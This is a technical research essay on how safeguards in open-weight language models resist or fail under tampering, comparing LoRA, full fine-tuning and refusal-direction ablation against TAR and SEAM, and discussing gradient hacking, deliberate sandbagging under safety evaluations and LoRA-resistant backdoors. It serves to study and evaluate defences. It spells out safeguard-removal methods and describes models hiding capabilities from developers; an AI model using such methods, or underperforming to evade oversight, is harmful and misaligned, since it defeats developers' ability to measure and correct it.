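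However, the comparison with image classifiers fails in one respect: their attackers may change the image only by a set amount, while attackers of open-weight models have no such limit. If no adversarial example exists within the limit, no amount of computation will find one. A defence for an open-weight model can only change how much effort an attack takes. Athalye and colleagues don't count effort, so they wouldn't consider a defence more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. That rule is sensible for image classifiers, but it would rule out every possible defence for open-weight models.

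The comparison also doesn't discredit TAR's general approach, because TAR is a form of adversarial training, the one approach whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce. They did note that training a classifier against one kind of distortion gives only limited robustness to other kinds. A defence can therefore be narrow without masking anything, if it resists the attacks it was trained on but few others. A masked defence would fail even against a better attack of the same kind. TAR has failed in both ways, since both adapters and a more stable version of full fine-tuning got past it.

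Athalye and colleagues recommend that testers design attacks after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works, and score each image by the attack that works best on it. Kuo and colleagues scored their direct edits this way. This scoring favours the attacker but may be realistic, since someone with the weights can keep several edited copies and use whichever one answers.

### Resistance as a price

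A middle view is that resistance makes harmful changes take more work but doesn't rule them out. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat protecting open weights as increasing the number of training steps that harmful fine-tuning takes. They distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to break the safeguard, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. They think slowing training is worthwhile in the safety regime because it prevents accidents and helps developers act responsibly and avoid liability. They are pessimistic about the security regime, and they prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of such defences by making the model somewhat larger.

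Using the same symbols as before, the price of lowering a model's safety score to $s$ is

$$P_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; c(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S\big(a(\theta)\big) \le s, \;\; U\big(a(\theta)\big) \ge u$$

If resistance is measured as the price of changing the model, that price is the cost of the cheapest method that works. If full fine-tuning costs $100 and a direct edit costs $5, a defence that raises the cost of fine-tuning to $10,000 leaves the price at $5. Measuring resistance this way therefore still requires considering every cheap method, at least when the person changing the model is looking for one.

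Accidents are different because the user isn't looking for the easiest way to remove a safeguard. Someone who fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations will use whatever method is convenient. The relevant figure is therefore average resistance across the methods people use, weighted by how often they use each one. Qi and colleagues agree that protection against accidents is progress if the developer labels it correctly. But if Stastny is right that nearly everyone fine-tunes open-weight models with LoRA, resistance to full fine-tuning protects few users even from accidents.

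It's less clear how much making attacks harder helps against weak attackers. In one of Rosati and colleagues' comparisons, fully recovering the biology score took about 30 steps for RMU and about 66 for TAR. Doubling a few minutes of work would deter almost nobody. Requiring a hundred times as much work might exclude hobbyists, but only until someone with more money or skill published an altered copy.

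### Who chooses the parameterization

All of this assumes that the person changing the model can choose how to change it. An attacker with the weights can, for example by training adapters or by rewriting the model as the same function with different numbers (as in the earlier example of $abx$). A developer training its own model typically uses one optimizer and one parameterization, and may not know that the model is resistant. Resistance that barely hinders an attacker could therefore still prevent a developer from changing the model.

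This possibility matters most for a hypothesis called gradient hacking. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) calls it mesa-optimization when a trained model is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the one its developers trained it on. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) suggested that such a model might deliberately act to influence how gradient descent changes it, for example so that its objective stays the same.

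Hubinger's example was a model that checks whether its objective is intact and performs terribly if it isn't. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for each weight with the other weights held fixed, including those that perform the check. Any change to the objective therefore seems to make the loss worse, so gradient descent avoids it. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, a post from December 2022, notes that Hubinger no longer endorses this example.

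*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) explains why such a scheme would probably fail. Gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the loss, including the weights that perform the check, so a model can't shield part of itself. Each update also depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a large loss a short distance away doesn't prevent a step toward it. That step may trigger the failure, but later steps then remove its cause.

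Attempts to build a gradient hacker have had little success so far. A commenter on Hubinger's post described training a small network to read handwritten digits but mistake 3s for 8s, while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. Further training on correct labels fixed the error, although the commenter hadn't tried very hard to prevent this. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) summarises a long group discussion about constructing an example by hand. The discussion produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

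The most relevant exception allowed in the sceptical post is that gradient descent makes slow progress where the loss curves sharply in some directions and is almost flat in others. A gradient hacker there could survive for a long time, perhaps an entire training run. These regions depend on the parameterization, and Rosati and colleagues create them on purpose. They stretch some weight matrices in a few directions and add layers that cancel the effect on the output, so the model computes the same function but learns more slowly. This shows that the kind of resistance a gradient hacker would need can exist. But Rosati and colleagues edited the weights from outside, which a model in training can't do. A developer could also look for this resistance by measuring the curvature, which doesn't require understanding the model's reasoning.

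### What TAR shows about gradient hacking

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a post from March 2026, uses TAR as evidence about whether a model could resist supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on examples of correct answers. A developer can use SFT to find out what a model is capable of, by training it on some dangerous questions and testing it on others. To hide its abilities, a model would have to prevent this training from working. TAR's developers tried to produce weights with roughly that property. They had full control of the optimizer and the data, and could change any weight directly, yet attackers can still undo TAR within several hundred steps. The task should be harder for a model, because it can influence training only through its own activations and outputs.

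The argument is reasonable when applied to a developer who tries hard to reveal a model's abilities, because that developer is in the same position as an attacker. It is weaker for ordinary training. Some of the individual attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated failed, and a developer who ran one of them once and stopped would have concluded that the model knew little hazardous biology. The post also concedes that tamper-resistance methods may not be very good yet, and that a mesa-optimizer might appear early in training, whereas developers usually apply methods like TAR at the end. However, TAR reduced mathematics and programming ability so much that a developer would notice, and a gradient hacker would presumably have to avoid such side effects.

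TAR therefore shows that a model can have weights that make some ordinary training runs fail. It isn't evidence that a model would seek such weights or could find them.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, gives a model more influence. The researchers behind *Exploration Hacking* (April 2026) deliberately trained models to underperform on certain tasks and then tried to restore the ability with reinforcement learning. Their method samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the group:

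$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, every $r_i - \bar{r}$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This kind of training can't strengthen the right approach if the model never tries it.

On multiple-choice biology questions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 25% to over 50% in a model trained to answer wrongly, but didn't improve a model trained to pick the shortest answer. A lack of variety in the second model's answers can't fully explain this, because that model broke its rule about a fifth of the time. In a coding experiment, another model passed about 65% of tests normally but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the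 gap, but supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions did in about 100 steps. Supervised fine-tuning took only 10 steps in a biology experiment of the same type.

A developer who had used only reinforcement learning would have badly underestimated what these models could do. Supervised fine-tuning worked because the developer supplied the answers, which isn't always possible for abilities the developer can't demonstrate. The models resisted by controlling the data they learned from, which strictly speaking isn't gradient hacking. As with TAR, people built the resistance in, and there is little evidence that models do anything similar unprompted. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, from February 2026, suggests that one of Anthropic's models strengthened its own good motives during reinforcement learning by constantly describing them, but says that under natural conditions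 the model was "generally, probably not" doing so intentionally.

Training can also fail to reveal an ability when the model has no hidden objective. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats as the greater concern "more boring failures", such as a model that would do better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating human examples, or fine-tuning that needs more examples than the developer has. A developer can reduce the risk from resistance to one kind of update by trying adapters and other optimizers as well as full fine-tuning, as an attacker would, and keeping the highest score. TAR's failure against adapters helps here, because adapters could reveal an ability that full fine-tuning misses.

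## Why a low-rank adapter can succeed where full fine-tuning fails

An adapter usually trains about one percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning could in principle reach any weights that the adapter can. If an adapter undoes a safeguard that survives full fine-tuning, the difference must therefore come from the path that training takes from the released weights.

### What an adapter trains

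Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. With LoRA, the running model uses

$$W = W_0 + sBA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $s$ is a fixed scale. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. As Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, describe it, training normally begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the attacker starts from exactly the released model.

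For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 adjusts 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, which is 1/128 as many. The adapter has slightly fewer degrees of freedom than that, because many pairs of $B$ and $A$ have the same product. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product unchanged.

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, which full fine-tuning would use directly. The chain rule gives the gradients for the two thin matrices:

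$$\nabla_B L = s\,G A^{\top} \qquad\qquad \nabla_A L = s\,B^{\top} G$$

While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero too, so the first step changes only $B$, by $-\eta s\,GA^{\top}$. The resulting change in $W$ is

$$\Delta W = -\eta s^2\, G A^{\top} A$$

A full fine-tuning step would be $-\eta G$. The extra factor $A^{\top}A$ removes the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to all the rows of $A$. With rank 16, what remains lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space. Random vectors with 4096 entries are nearly perpendicular to one another, so if the rows of $A$ have a length of about one, $A^{\top}A$ leaves the part of the gradient in that subspace nearly unchanged. On average this part has 16/4096, or 1/256, of the gradient's squared length, and so about 1/16 of its length. With $s = 1$, the adapter's first step therefore moves $W$ about a sixteenth as far as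 full fine-tuning would at the same learning rate.

After the first step, $B$ is no longer zero, so $A$ also starts to change, which turns the slice towards more useful directions. The gradient for each thin matrix is proportional to the other matrix, as with $a$ and $b$ in the earlier example of $abx$, so an adapter tends to start slowly and speed up as $B$ grows.

### What an adapter's success proves

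When the attacker adds $sBA$ to $W_0$, the result is an ordinary matrix that full fine-tuning could also have produced. In symbols,

$$\min_{\Delta}\, L(W_0 + \Delta) \;\le\; \min_{B,\,A}\, L(W_0 + sBA)$$

where $\Delta$ can be any matrix of the right size. If an adapter achieves a low loss on harmful data, then weights with a low loss exist, and full fine-tuning can't have failed for lack of them. The defence obstructed a path to the harmful weights but left the weights themselves within reach.

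The mere existence of harmful weights would prove very little. Tamirisa and colleagues made their TAR models by further training Llama 3, so the original Llama weights are one harmful setting that every TAR model could in principle return to. The same goes for any safeguard that a developer adds to a finished model. What an adapter's success adds is that gradient descent can get from the released weights to harmful ones, within an ordinary budget and without knowing the original weights. It also shows that a low-rank change to each matrix is enough. (A low-rank change isn't necessarily a small one, because a single direction can change by a large amount.)

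A successful attack may teach the model hazardous knowledge rather than recover it, since the attacker trains on hazardous text and an adapter with 131,072 numbers per matrix can store quite a few facts. A side result from Qi and colleagues is better evidence that the model had the knowledge all along. When they trained TAR's biology model on biology text, some runs also recovered its accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology text is very unlikely to have taught the model cybersecurity, so the training must have restored access to knowledge that was still there.

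A developer who has tested only low-rank adapters can't claim resistance to full fine-tuning. Even if every rank-16 adapter fails, a higher-rank change to the released weights may still make the model harmful, and full fine-tuning may find that change.

### How a smaller search can be faster

An example with two parameters shows how restricting a search can speed it up. Let the loss be

$$L(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000\,u^2 + v^2\right)$$

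which is lowest when both parameters are zero. The numbers 1000 and 1 are the curvatures, which say how quickly the slope changes along each direction. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$u \leftarrow (1 - 1000\eta)\,u \qquad\qquad v \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\,v$$

Suppose that $u$ is almost right already, with an error of one millionth, and that the attacker needs to bring $v$ down from 1.

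With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the error in $u$ by −9. After seven steps, the error has grown from a millionth to nearly 5 and the loss has risen from 0.5 to over 11,000, while $v$ has fallen by only 7%. With a learning rate of 0.001, the error in $u$ disappears in one step, but $v$ shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 4,600 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. If the attacker changes only $v$, a learning rate of 0.5 is safe. The error in $v$ then halves at each step and falls below 1% of its starting value after seven steps.

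The good solution is in the same place in all three cases. A tester who allowed 500 steps and varied only the learning rate of the full search would probably conclude that this model resists fine-tuning, even though an attacker who changed the right parameter would need seven steps.

The example is generous to adapters in one respect, because the attacker knows which direction is gentle. A real adapter starts with a random $A$, and with only two parameters a random direction would usually be steep. Having more dimensions helps a great deal. Suppose there are 4096 directions, one with curvature 1000 and the rest with curvature 1. A random 16-dimensional slice contains on average only 1/256 of the stiff direction's squared length, so the steepest curvature within the slice is about

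$$1 + \frac{999}{256} \approx 4.9$$

Gradient descent is stable as long as the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. That limit is 0.002 for the full search and about 0.41 within the slice, roughly 200 times higher. The random slice avoids most of the stiff direction, and choosing it doesn't require knowing that direction.

This argument holds only if few directions are stiff. If half of all directions were stiff, a random slice would be about as steep as the whole space. A defence can also make the loss steep along the directions that adapters use, as Rosati and colleagues do by stretching weight matrices. The slice must also contain a good solution, or turn towards one as $A$ changes. Shuttleworth and colleagues report that Aghajanyan and colleagues achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning by changing a small number of parameters, which suggests that a small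 slice can contain a good solution. But that finding is about ordinary models, and a defended model might need a more complicated change.

### The matched attacks on TAR

Adapters could already remove ordinary safety training cheaply in 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, the paper by Lermen and colleagues mentioned earlier, an adapter cut the model's refusal rate on 783 harmful questions from 78.9% to 0.4%, while its MMLU score went from 62% to 63%. But Meta hadn't hardened that model against tampering, and full fine-tuning would presumably have worked as well, with more hardware, so the result doesn't show that adapters can succeed where full fine-tuning fails.

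Two attacks on TAR allow a more direct comparison because they differed only in whether they used LoRA. In the original evaluation, only the LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard.

At these settings, full fine-tuning was unreliable but could work, so its contrast with the adapter is smaller than the phrase "succeeds where full fine-tuning fails" suggests. The adapter's full fine-tuning counterpart partly succeeded on its first run, with 45% on the biology questions, and exceeded 60% on the best of Qi and colleagues' five repeats.

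The revised TAR evaluation contains six more pairs of this kind, two each for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues reported varying robustness there, so adapters don't always break TAR. These attacks ran for 500 steps instead of 1,000, which may have helped the defence.

Extra computation doesn't explain the adapter's success. Qi and colleagues estimate that the adapter attack took about 7.1 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly a fifth fewer than the 8.9 × 10¹⁷ for the matched full fine-tuning attack. The difference is modest because the computer still has to run the whole model and pass gradients back through its layers, and avoids only calculating gradients for the frozen weights. LoRA mainly reduces memory use, so a defender who measures attacks by arithmetic operations alone will see little difference between the two.

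### Exploding gradients

Qi and colleagues found instability at the start of full fine-tuning, with extremely large gradients and a jump in the loss. This instability looks a lot like the runaway error in $u$.

TAR's training could easily have produced such a landscape. Its simulated attacks for biology all began at full strength. One way to keep the model's predictions close to uniform after such attacks is to surround the released weights with slopes so steep that a normal first step moves the model into a region where it predicts almost nothing. Nobody designed TAR to work this way, but its loss doesn't rule it out.

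If the early steps cause full fine-tuning to fail, it should succeed when those steps are gentler. Qi and colleagues' more stable version of the attack consistently succeeded and, by their estimate, used no more computation than the original. This is strong evidence that TAR's resistance depended on how the attack began, and that adapters are not uniquely able to overcome it.

How a large gradient damages the model is less certain than the two-parameter example suggests. The example uses plain gradient descent, in which a gradient that is 1,000 times larger produces a step that is 1,000 times larger. The attacks used a version of Adam, a common optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size:

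$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\text{average of recent } g}{\sqrt{\text{average of recent } g^2}}$$

On the first step, the two averages contain only one gradient, so every weight moves by about $\eta$ however large that gradient is. Billions of weights moving together in a steep direction could still do a lot of damage. One huge gradient could also inflate the average in the denominator and make later steps too small. With common settings, a gradient 1,000 times the usual size could leave steps at about a hundredth of their normal size a hundred steps later. The attacker's loss would then plateau for a long time. Tamirisa and colleagues observed such a plateau, although other mechanisms could also cause one. Gentler early updates might avoid both problems if the first updates are what make the gradients explode.

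### Do adapters succeed for the same reason?

A reasonable hypothesis is that LoRA gets past TAR because it, too, starts with small changes to the weights. The main support is that the matched attacks used the same learning rate but probably didn't change the weights by the same amount. Under Adam, the first step changes each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$. Each weight in $W$ then changes by a sum of 16 terms of random sign, each about $s\eta/64$ in size if the rows of $A$ have length one. This sum is typically about $s\eta/16$, whereas full fine-tuning would change the same weight by $\eta$. Unless $s$ is large, the adapter attack therefore starts with much smaller changes to the model.

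Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR against both full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. The same attack succeeded from some initializations and failed from others. Instability would produce this pattern, because small differences between runs grow quickly along a stiff direction. Adapters have another source of variation, because the randomly initialized $A$ determines which subspace they search first.

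However, Qi and colleagues published gradient curves only for full fine-tuning, so the curves don't show whether the adapter avoided the explosion. A direct test would be to increase the adapter's steps until they move $W$ as far as full fine-tuning does. If the hypothesis is right, the adapter should then become unreliable too. If it keeps working, the low-rank restriction must help for some other reason, such as avoiding the stiff directions altogether.

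A simpler explanation is that TAR obstructs the attacks it was trained on and few others. Its simulated attacks never used adapters and never began gently, so it wasn't trained against either LoRA or the improved version of full fine-tuning. The existing experiments can't separate this explanation from the one about early instability, and both may be true. The distinction matters for Roger's suggestion that developers add adapters to the simulated attacks. This might work if TAR fails only because it wasn't trained against adapters. If its resistance consists of instability, the added training might only teach the model to disrupt the adapters' usual starting steps, which an attacker could also adjust.

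### Where adapters are weaker

According to Shuttleworth and colleagues, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA struggles to match full fine-tuning on hard tasks such as writing code, but that a model trained with LoRA loses less of its ability on unrelated tasks. Full fine-tuning may therefore suit an attacker who needs to teach a model something difficult, while an adapter may suit one who only needs to restore an ability the model already has, because the altered model is more likely to stay useful.

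Shuttleworth and colleagues looked in the weights for the source of such differences. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes one input direction, scales it and sends it to one output direction. They compared the strongest pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing pieces, while LoRA often added strong new ones, called "intruder dimensions", whose directions were unlike any of the old ones. Two models with the same score on a task can therefore have quite different weights. The researchers found intruder dimensions in Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights at ranks up to 256, but none in a model trained on mathematics at rank 2048, whose weights resembled those from full fine-tuning.

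The intruder dimensions seem to cause forgetting. In one Llama 2 model, shrinking the strongest one in each matrix to 30% of its size cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the trained task by only 0.1%. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most comparisons, even when both had learned the task equally well. But it forgot more at high learning rates, and a small model trained on six tasks in a row lost its earlier abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

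Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off, are a clearer case of adapters doing worse. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) examined text classifiers that someone had tampered with so that a rare word or fixed sentence made them give a chosen wrong label. Full fine-tuning on clean data partly removes the backdoor, while doing the same with LoRA often leaves it in place.

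Other researchers had mostly blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. They consider the margin on an input containing the trigger, which is the score for the right label minus the score for the attacker's label. The original weights push this margin down by an amount proportional to $\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, and the adapter pushes it up by at least an amount proportional to $s(\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}})\,\sigma_\Delta$. The right label is certain to win once

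$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the most that the original matrix and the unscaled adapter can stretch any input. The $\rho$s measure the strength of the backdoor, how much the adapter favours the right label on clean inputs, and how much the trigger can disturb the adapter's contribution. (Luong and Chen assume that the original weights push the margin down by at least the stated amount. The result needs it to be exactly that amount, or less.)

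The rank doesn't appear in this condition. With a backdoor strength of 0.5, a difference of 0.25 between the other two $\rho$s and an original matrix 50 times as strong as the adapter, $s$ would have to exceed 100. Luong and Chen found that adapters were far weaker than the original matrices throughout the models they measured. One reason is that the adapter has little to learn from clean data. A poisoned BERT model classified 86% of the clean test examples correctly before any further training on that task.

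This is consistent with the results on TAR, because the two kinds of training have different aims. An attacker who trains on hazardous biology uses a loss that directly measures the ability they want. When someone trains a poisoned classifier on clean data, the loss never involves the trigger, so the backdoor can disappear only as a side effect. Small updates make this less likely because they produce few side effects. Against TAR, however, small updates may help by keeping an adapter from setting off the early instability.

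Full fine-tuning may therefore be the more dangerous method when a safeguard is lost by accident, for example when a user trains on harmless data and weakens the model's refusals. A defence could also resist adapters and still fail against full fine-tuning. A test suite needs both methods, even if one is weaker on average, and TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, includes both. The backdoor results also matter to a developer who downloads someone else's model and adapts it with LoRA, because good accuracy on clean data afterwards is not evidence that a backdoor is gone.

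## What refusal-direction edits and steering show about what a model still contains

Training an adapter on hazardous text may teach the model new information as well as stop it from refusing, so the attack's success doesn't show what the model knew beforehand. Removing the refusal direction gives clearer evidence. The attacker finds this direction by running the model on requests, without supplying any answers, and then removes it from the weights. If the edited model gives a correct and detailed answer, it must already have contained the substance of that answer.

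### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they started from the difference in average activations described earlier:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $\mu$ is an average residual-stream vector at one layer and one position in the text. Averaging cancels most of the differences between requests, such as topic, and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. Scaling $v$ to length one gives the refusal direction $r$.

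They computed this difference at many places in each model and kept the candidate that did best on three tests. Removing it had to stop refusals and leave answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals. The search only involves running the model, and it took about an hour for the largest models.

The models initially refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. After the refusal direction was removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

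The side effects were small. In the largest Llama 3 model, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Accuracy on this test fell from 61.8% to 59.5% in that model and also fell in the others. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover subjects such as misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. They also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes only the direction's effect. The direction may represent something like harm or danger, which the model then responds to by refusing.

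### Removing a direction from activations or from weights

Directional ablation takes an activation $x$ and subtracts the part that lies along $r$:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

For example, let $r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (2,\ 1)$. Then $r \cdot x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the part of $x$ along $r$ is $(1.2,\ 1.6)$ and the remainder is $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. The remainder is perpendicular to $r$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$.

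The attacker can get the same result by changing the weights. Any matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

Suppose that a layer takes an internal vector $t$ and adds $Wt$ to the stream. Ablating the sum gives

$$(x + Wt) - r r^{\top}(x + Wt) = \big(x - r r^{\top}x\big) + W't$$

If $x$ has no component along $r$, the bracket is just $x$ and the result is $x + W't$, which is what the edited layer produces. The attacker also edits the matrix that turns tokens into the stream's first vectors, so that $x$ never has such a component. The same argument then applies at each later layer. In the example, a layer that would have written $(2,\ 1)$ now writes $(0.8,\ -0.6)$.

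The equivalence holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream, including any constants that layers add, because a single unedited layer can put the component back.

The change to each matrix, $-r(r^{\top}W)$, is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1. A rank-1 adapter covering the same matrices could reproduce it exactly with $B = r$, $A = -r^{\top}W$ and $s = 1$. LoRA can therefore represent this edit, but the attacker finds it without training. Every matrix uses the same $r$, and the formula determines the rest. If the model's residual stream has 4096 entries, the attacker needs to find only 4096 numbers for the whole edit, whereas a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 numbers for each $4096 \times 4096$ matrix.

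This calculation does not use the gradient, so a defence that makes the loss steep, flat or misleading has no effect on it. The calculation could still fail if the defence rearranged the activations so that a difference of averages no longer identified refusal.

### Steering with a fixed vector

With the same direction, activation steering is

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ encourages refusal, and a negative one discourages it. Unlike ablation, steering makes the same change for every input. With $\alpha = -2$ and the same numbers as before, steering also turns $(2,\ 1)$ into $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. But if the activation starts at $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, ablation does nothing, while steering moves it to $(-0.4,\ -2.2)$. This probably explains why Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed a model's ordinary predictions less than steering did.

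Steering a model to refuse has a similar problem. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered three models with directions taken from 11 kinds of refusal. At the strengths they report, most directions made the models refuse over 90% of harmful requests and a similar share of harmless ones. A model that refuses almost everything is useless, so this steering doesn't give a developer a safeguard.

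### SEAM's trap for fine-tuning

SEAM is a useful test of these edits because it protects a model by manipulating gradients. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) built it on Henderson and colleagues' idea of self-destructing models, but with the harsher aim of making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. The self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

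$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

Training pushes the cosine between the attacker's gradient, $g_a$, and the gradient on ordinary text, $g_b$, towards −1, so that they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the loss on ordinary text by approximately $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. When the cosine is negative, a step that makes the model more harmful therefore also makes it worse at ordinary text. For example, if both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.8 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the loss on ordinary text rises by about 0.08.

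The full loss has two more terms:

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \lambda_{\text{up}} L_{\text{up}} + \lambda_{\text{sd}} L_{\text{sd}}$$

The unlearning term $L_{\text{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in taking them. The term $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues found that this also preserved its usefulness better than training on ordinary text.

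In their experiments, weak attacks left the model largely harmless and strong attacks left it unusable. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but tested only harmful fine-tuning, including with LoRA. The trap works only if the attacker moves along $-g_a$ or close to it. Directional ablation doesn't move that way, and it works on models trained to refuse.

### How SEAM and TAR held up

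Kuo and colleagues used this kind of direct edit against SEAM and TAR. They edited one of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers at a time, at three strengths each, which gave the 96 versions mentioned earlier. On the BeaverTails requests, the success rates were 85% for the undefended model, 73% for SEAM and 26% for TAR.

One success among the 96 was enough to break a request. If each version succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success would be

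$$1 - (1 - p)^{96}$$

With $p = 0.05$ this is over 99%. TAR's 26% is far lower, so its edited versions must mostly have succeeded on the same requests. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly called 0.3% of answers harmful would produce a rate of 25% if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, so the real effect should be smaller. The unattacked models had only one attempt per request, which makes the comparison even more uneven.

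Kuo and colleagues also report results for a single edit, either picked at random or chosen because it did best on a separate set of requests.

| Attack success rate | Unattacked | One random edit | One pre-selected edit | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 4% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 30% | 68% |
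| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 5% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 30% | 40% | 77% |

The pre-selected edit is the closest to a single altered model that an attacker could publish. On BeaverTails it broke SEAM more than half the time and barely affected TAR. On HarmBench it broke SEAM only 8% of the time, but the best of five pre-selected edits reached 90%. The scoring method therefore doesn't explain SEAM's failure, as an attacker needs at most a handful of edited copies. Most of TAR's rise on BeaverTails, however, depends on many attempts.

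Kuo and colleagues report two figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% in their main comparison and 77% in their results for different numbers of attempts, although they describe the search as the same. The higher figure fits the rest of the data better, because the best of five random edits already reached 52% and the best of all 96 can't be lower. The figures for TAR on AdvBench also differ, at 62% and 68%, while those for SEAM agree throughout. They may have used two different TAR models or evaluations, but they don't explain the difference. Their TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, compared with 7% for the undefended model, so it was already a poor safeguard on that benchmark.

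TAR's low figure on BeaverTails also did not hold up in other tests. When a different judge model scored answers to other BeaverTails requests, the rate was 83% for TAR, 98% for SEAM and 99% for the undefended model. With a small Gemma model in place of Llama, TAR's rate under the original judge rose from 5% to 76%. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, and training against longer attacks might work better. They also edited only one layer at a time, so the other layers could still write along the refusal direction, and editing the whole model might have had a larger effect.

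Other safeguards share SEAM's weakness. The 2026 study *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* used two attacks that require no training on three models: an ordinary recent one, one whose developers built safety into its initial training, and a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack was refusal ablation, and the other combined malicious system prompts with the opening words of a compliant answer. Harmful responses rose substantially, and safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle against both attacks.

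### Refusal has more than one direction

The claim that a single direction controls refusal is a useful approximation, but Arditi and colleagues' own results already showed a sign of its limits. They gave one edited Llama 2 model 12 different system prompts, and the attack success rate averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the edit had removed everything that produces refusal, the system prompt shouldn't have mattered so much. An edited Qwen model varied much less, averaging 77% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

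Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on safety, missing information and requests the model can't carry out. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals but left 30 to 50% of several other kinds. On a test pool that mixed all the kinds, however, removing it turned only 2 to 14% of refusals into answers, which is hard to reconcile with its strong effect on safety refusals. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds worked on 70 to 87% of the pool, so one direction can still remove most refusals if the attacker estimates it from a broad enough set of requests.

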